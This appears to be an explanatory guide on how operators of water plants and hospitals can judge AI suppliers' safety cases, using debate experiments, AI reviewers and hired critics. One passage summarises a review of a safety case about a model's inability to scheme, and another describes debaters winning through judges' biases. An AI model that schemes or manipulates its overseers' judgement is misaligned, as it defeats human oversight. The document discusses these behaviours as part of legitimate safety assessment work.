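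The interlock's independence matters because if it shared a sensor with the AI and that sensor stuck at a low reading, the AI would add more chlorine and the interlock wouldn't stop it. MCAS had a similar weakness because a single faulty sensor could activate it. After the crashes, Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors, activate only once each time they showed that the nose was too high, and never push the nose down harder than a pilot could correct by pulling on the control column.

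The safeguard must also leave the plant in a safe state, which turning something off may not do. When the chlorine pump stops, untreated water could reach customers, so the company needs a second interlock that closes the outlet valve when chlorine is too low. The valve can stay closed only while there is enough treated water in storage. Neither interlock would limit the harmful by-products that form after a storm, because neither sensor measures them. The plant engineer still has to list the hazards and check that each has a safeguard.

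An AI system can also make the safeguards around it act more often. CNSC, ONR and NRC give the example of an AI tool that recommends less maintenance on a power plant's turbine. The turbine might then shut down unexpectedly more often, and the reactor with it, which would put extra demands on the reactor's safety systems. If a safety system fails once in 1,000 demands, an increase from one demand a year to five would cause five times as many failures on average. The operator should therefore count how often the AI triggers a safeguard and treat a rising number as a warning, even if nobody has been hurt.

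The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, shows the danger of removing such safeguards. It relied on software for some of the protection that hardware interlocks had provided in an earlier model. It gave six patients massive overdoses, and some died. Investigators later found similar errors in the earlier model's software, but the interlocks had prevented those errors from injuring anyone.

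Interlocks are much less useful for the triage tool, because its worst failure is to miss a seriously ill patient, and there is no machine to switch off. The hospital can add a simple rule that applies whatever the tool's score, such as sending every patient with dangerously low blood pressure straight to a senior nurse. Clinicians can write and check that rule themselves. But it won't protect seriously ill patients whose vital signs are normal, so the hospital still has to find out how often the tool is wrong about them.

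## Can a second expert or an AI assistant make a claim easier to judge?

An operator that can't judge a supplier's claim could hire an independent specialist to judge it. But if the specialist says the triage tool's test was too small and the supplier's expert says it was large enough, the clinical safety officer has to decide which of them to believe without knowing much about machine learning. An AI assistant would cost far less than a specialist, but the officer would also have to decide whether to believe the assistant.

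### Choosing between two experts

Plato asked how someone who isn't a doctor could tell a real doctor from a fraud. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes up a modern version of the problem, in which a novice has to choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use. For AI products, operators can get some of each:

| Goldman's evidence | What an operator can get for an AI product today |
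|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | The supplier's safety case or report, but rarely a rival's reply to it |
| Agreement among other experts | Which other operators use the product, and sometimes published tests |
| Credentials and other experts' appraisals | Degrees and job histories, and certificates that mostly cover how a company is run |
| Interests and biases | Who pays whom, which is easy to ask |
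| Track record | Results at other sites, though often for an earlier version |

Interests are often among the easiest of these to find out, and they can matter a lot. Goldman cites research which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

Agreement between experts is weaker evidence than it seems if they aren't independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so a thousand followers provide no more evidence than the guru alone. Suppose an expert approves 95% of sound products and 20% of unsound ones, like the better of the two invented readers at the start. If the odds that a product is sound are 4:1, the expert's approval raises them to 19:1. Approval from a second, equally good expert whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's would raise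 them to about 90:1. If the second expert just repeats the first one's opinion, the odds stay at 19:1. Similarly, if ten hospitals bought a tool because an eleventh had bought it, their purchases provide no more evidence than the eleventh's alone.

Experts' arguments are harder for a novice to use because they are full of what Goldman calls "esoteric" statements, which only experts can tell are true or false. A novice can still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none, which is some evidence that the first knows more. But Goldman warns against relying on quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing more. The warning applies even more to AI assistants, which answer almost everything quickly and smoothly.

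Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence, because a claim that only experts can judge now may be one that anyone can check later. Only a specialist can predict whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A hospital can use a silent trial in the same way. Before the trial, it could ask the supplier's expert and its own specialist to write down how many patients in 1,000 the tool will flag, and how many of those alerts will be correct. Afterwards, a nurse can see whose predictions were closer. One good prediction might be luck, but several would give the hospital a reason to trust that expert on questions it can't check.

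The philosophy paper *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that novices who try to choose between experts won't reliably end up with better justified judgements. This seems fair for jurors, who hear two experts once and can't investigate further. An operator is usually in a better position because it can delay the decision and run a test.

### What a hired critic can do

A supplier that wants to show its product is safe has to support every step of a long argument, while a critic needs to find only one important step that fails and can point the reader straight to it. The plant engineer might take a week to read a 300-page safety case. If a critic writes that the trial took place at a groundwater works and cites page 212, the engineer can check this in a minute and already knows why it matters.

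*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an external review of the safety case Google DeepMind published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. One step in the argument was that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to do so.

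The reviewers replied by citing two accidents, neither of which required stealth. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Only the second accident meets the reviewers' definition of severe financial harm, a loss of more than $1 billion, but one counterexample is enough. A hospital manager could understand this objection and check it in a newspaper archive.

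They also raised even simpler objections. The safety case didn't define "severe harm" or make clear whether the "internal deployment" it covered meant all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four months of full-time work. At a specialist's cost of $150,000 a year, that would be $50,000, which a group of hospitals could afford but a small town's water company could not. The reviewers also had little contact with Google DeepMind and didn't have its hazard analysis. An operator could do better by requiring the supplier to share such documents before it signs the contract.

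Critics can be wrong too, and a critic who earns a fee for each objection has a reason to invent some. Suppose that a critic leads the reader to a flaw in 60% of unsound products, but also convinces the reader of a flaw that doesn't matter in 10% of sound ones. If 80 out of 100 products were sound, the reader would accept objections to 12 unsound products and 8 sound ones. Of the 20 products with an accepted objection, 8 (40%) would be sound, compared with 72 (90%) of the other 80. If the critic raised more false alarms, an accepted objection would be weaker evidence that a product is unsound, so the operator should pay a flat fee and check each objection itself.

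### Debates between AI models

AI researchers have tested whether opposition helps a less informed judge, because they expect people to have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In the best-known experiment, by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, a debate worked like this:

1. The judge saw a hard question about a science-fiction story and two possible answers, but couldn't read the story.
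2. Two copies of an AI model, which had the whole story, argued for different answers over three rounds.
3. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked each quote that matched the text as verified.
4. The judge chose an answer.

For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for only one of the answers. The researchers made sure this answer was wrong half the time.

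*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes a similar comparison using factual claims about COVID-19. The judges were members of the public, some with mainstream views on COVID-19 and some with sceptical ones, and they gave an opinion both before and after hearing from the AI. These are the shares of correct judgements in the two experiments:

| | No help | One AI adviser | AI debate |
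|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| COVID-19 claims, human judges | 61% to 63% | 60% | 70% |

After a debate, Khan and colleagues' human judges nearly matched the 89% that people who could read the texts had scored in earlier research. But the researchers kept only the best 21 of the 30 judges they recruited, after a training and test phase, so ordinary hospital staff might do worse.

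Debate helped much less with the COVID-19 claims, where judges still got three in ten wrong. If judges were equally likely to misjudge a true claim as a false one, a judge's acceptance would multiply the odds that a claim was true by about 2.3 (0.70/0.30), compared with about 7 (0.88/0.12) for the questions about stories.

Hearing from a single adviser lowered accuracy from 63% to 56% among judges with mainstream views on COVID-19. Advisers also tended to make judges more confident whether or not the judges were right, so a misled judge would have had little reason to suspect a mistake.

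Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of making AI models more persuasive. They had one model write up to 16 versions of an argument and another choose the most convincing. With AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because the debater with the true answer gained more from the extra skill than its opponent. But more persuasive single advisers led to less accurate verdicts. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which summarizes this research, attributes this to judges agreeing more often with a stronger adviser.

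A debate about a story is only partly like a dispute over a safety case. The story contains the answer, and one of the two options is correct. A safety case may leave out the most important hazard, and both debaters could miss it. A genuine quote from a story settles what happened in it, but a genuine quote from a trial report shows only what the supplier wrote. The results therefore apply best to disputes about what a document contains, such as where it says a trial took place. Disputes about the quality of the evidence are probably more like the COVID-19 claims.

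Debaters may also win for bad reasons. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes a planned experiment in which 400 people would each judge one debate. In some debates, one side would benefit from a possible bias in the judge, such as a preference for jargon or long answers, a failure to notice fallacies, or anchoring (giving too much weight to early information). The researchers predicted that each bias would shift judgements towards that side. An operator could avoid jargon and long answers by telling both assistants to write in plain English and setting a word limit.

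### AI reviewers of safety cases

An operator that uses AI to review a safety case needs to know what share of the real flaws the AI finds (its recall) and what share of its objections are correct (its precision). Neither is easy to measure, because somebody has to know what the real flaws are.

Early work used models that are now very old. *CoDefeater* (2024), for example, tested whether GPT-3.5 could find defeaters in two safety cases. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) reviewed 14 works on using language models for assurance cases, which include safety cases. Only eight described testing whether the method worked.

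Some of the tests asked a model about notation, but the answers are in manuals on the internet. Others checked whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had already written. In one, a model completely matched more than half of the defeaters to an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. But the published examples were older than the models' training data, so a model might have been repeating what it had seen. Graydon and Lehman of NASA concluded that none of the studies had shown that the methods worked. They also pointed out that a checklist of common defeaters might help people as much as an AI model, and that nobody had compared the two.

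In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) asked four models to review four published assurance cases: two for car systems, one for a pump that gives patients painkillers, and one for a messaging server. Each model reviewed each case against four criteria, with three styles of instruction and five repeats, which produced 960 reviews in total. One of the researchers then rated how informative, coherent and useful each review was, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

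One criterion was whether the argument was strong enough to support its conclusion, which is what an operator most wants to know. The four models' average usefulness scores on this criterion ranged from 3.4 to 4.6 with simple instructions and from 2.7 to 3.6 with detailed step-by-step instructions. So the reviews were only moderately useful, even with detailed instructions that a hospital would probably need help to write.

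The researchers had no agreed list of the real flaws, so they couldn't calculate precision or recall, but they did describe some hits, misses and false alarms. The pump's safety case used the label G3 for two different claims, one about delivering too much painkiller and one about delivering too little. DeepSeek-R1 correctly pointed out that the first claim had no evidence beneath it. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both claims lacked evidence, but the second had some. A nurse could look at the diagram and see which objection was right without knowing how the pump works.

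All four models sometimes overlooked claims that had no support, and none consistently found every duplicated label. They also called supporting documents vague when the researchers hadn't provided them. An operator could avoid some of these false alarms by giving the assistant the whole file, but Yu and colleagues mention that an air traffic control safety case can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

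The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025. Today's models are much more capable, so they probably miss fewer flaws, but researchers will need to test them on safety cases with known flaws to measure any improvement.

Human specialists can't easily provide the missing answers, because they often disagree about which objections are good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed two reviewers' ratings of 172 defeaters written by GPT-4. The reviewers had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on how well it explained what the flaw was, where it was, and why it mattered. For 75 defeaters about a car's cruise control, the reviewers gave the same "why" score 56% of the time. Chance alone would have produced 57%, given how often each reviewer used each score. Their strongest agreement, on where the flaw was in the same case,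 was only moderate.

Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to give the scores instead. In a test on defeaters that the reviewers had disagreed about, it gave the top score for "why" to 40 out of 42 in the cruise control case and 46 out of 50 in the Large Hadron Collider case. Such a program would be consistent but would hardly help an operator decide which objections to read first.

Asking a second model takes little effort, but it may not provide much independent evidence. Bloomfield asked ChatGPT and Gemini for defeaters to the same project and compared the lists. From the overlap, he roughly estimated that the 40 or so listed defeaters came from a total of about 70, using the same kind of reasoning as for the fallacies that both human reviewers had missed. He called this estimate speculative and noted that the two models have similar training data, so they may both miss the same defeaters,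 which would make the true total higher. The lists included the general type of the defeater he considered most important, but not the specific one.

### When AI also writes the safety case

Suppliers can use the same models to write their safety cases. Half of the works that Graydon and Lehman reviewed proposed using AI to generate arguments or parts of them. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) warns that AI-generated cases could be difficult to distinguish from human-written ones.

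A supplier's safety case argues for only one side, so the clinical safety officer is in much the same position as the judges who heard from a single adviser. The supplier could also have a model write 16 versions and choose the most convincing, as Khan and colleagues did, and that version could still contain no false statements.

Even specialists can be swayed by presentation. Bloomfield, who has worked on safety cases for decades, asks in the same slides why he preferred the "worse" safety report.

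AI also makes a long, well-organised document weaker evidence of careful work. Writing a 300-page safety case once took a supplier's engineers months, and they might have found hazards while doing it. Bloomfield warns that using AI can displace this thinking. An operator can check whether the engineers understand the safety case by asking them to explain a few steps in a meeting, including why they rejected the alternatives. If they can't, the document probably doesn't reflect their own understanding.

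An assistant that simplifies a safety case for the operator can also distort its claims. Bloomfield had Gemini Pro translate 285 real safety claims into a simple logical form and then back into English. In 36 of them (13%), the meaning changed or part of it was lost. One claim lost a clause about what was "necessary to support safe operations". The logical form was very basic, so an ordinary summary would probably lose less, but the operator should still check the original wording of any claim that affects the decision.

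### One safety case, two assistants

Suppose the chlorine controller's supplier responds to the earlier objections by running a new trial on the water company's own river from April to September, then sends a new 200-page safety case. The plant engineer gives it to two AI assistants from different companies, neither connected with the supplier, and instructs one to attack the safety case and the other to defend it.

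The engineer lets the attacker raise only five objections, starting with the problems that could cause the most harm. Both assistants must quote the passages they rely on and suggest a record or test that could show which of them is right.

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for recording objections like these. It includes who raised the objection, why it matters, which part of the system it affects, and how someone could resolve it. They based the form on 46 papers and tried it on two examples, but haven't yet tested whether it helps users. A shortened version might look like this, with invented results:

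| Attacker's objection | Defender's reply | What the engineer finds |
|---|---|---|
| The trial missed the autumn and winter floods | It included nine days of high flow | The flow log shows that 31 of the last 40 flood days fell between October and March. The objection stands |
| Nothing shows that the pump delivers the dose it is told to | Page 141 describes a calibration test | Page 141 and the plant's own calibration records agree. The objection fails |
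| The alarm test covered only sudden sensor faults | The supplier used the plant's maintenance records | The log lists 14 faults, and 9 of them developed slowly. The supplier tested none of those 9. The objection stands |
| The controller may behave erratically if flow and organic matter change together | It behaved well in 10,000 simulations | Open. A specialist must judge whether the simulations were realistic |
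| The latest update may have made the controller worse in rare conditions | The supplier repeated its standard tests | Open. A specialist must judge whether the tests cover those conditions |

The engineer can settle three of the five disagreements in an afternoon without knowing machine learning or deciding which assistant argued better. The defender loses two of the arguments but is still useful, because its page reference lets the engineer dismiss the pump objection quickly. A specialist would then answer two specific questions instead of reviewing 200 pages. If the company can't afford a specialist, it could refuse the update and keep staff in control whenever flow and organic matter are both changing quickly.

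These results don't show that the rest of the safety case is sound. For example, the plant's liquid chlorine solution weakens when stored in hot weather, so the pump could deliver the right volume but too little chlorine. If the supplier never mentions storage, both assistants might miss this, but someone who works at the plant in August would know. The engineer should show the list of objections to the shift staff and ask what else could go wrong.

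The company can also test how well the attacking assistant finds flaws. A specialist could take a safety case they have already checked and plant ten flaws in it, for example by changing the trial site or deleting a hazard. If the assistant finds seven, it catches an estimated 70% of flaws of that kind, though with only ten flaws the true figure could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The specialist can also count how many of its other objections are false alarms. Twenty water companies could share the cost of making a larger set of planted flaws and use it to test every new assistant, as long as they kept it off the internet, where it might end up in the next model's training data.
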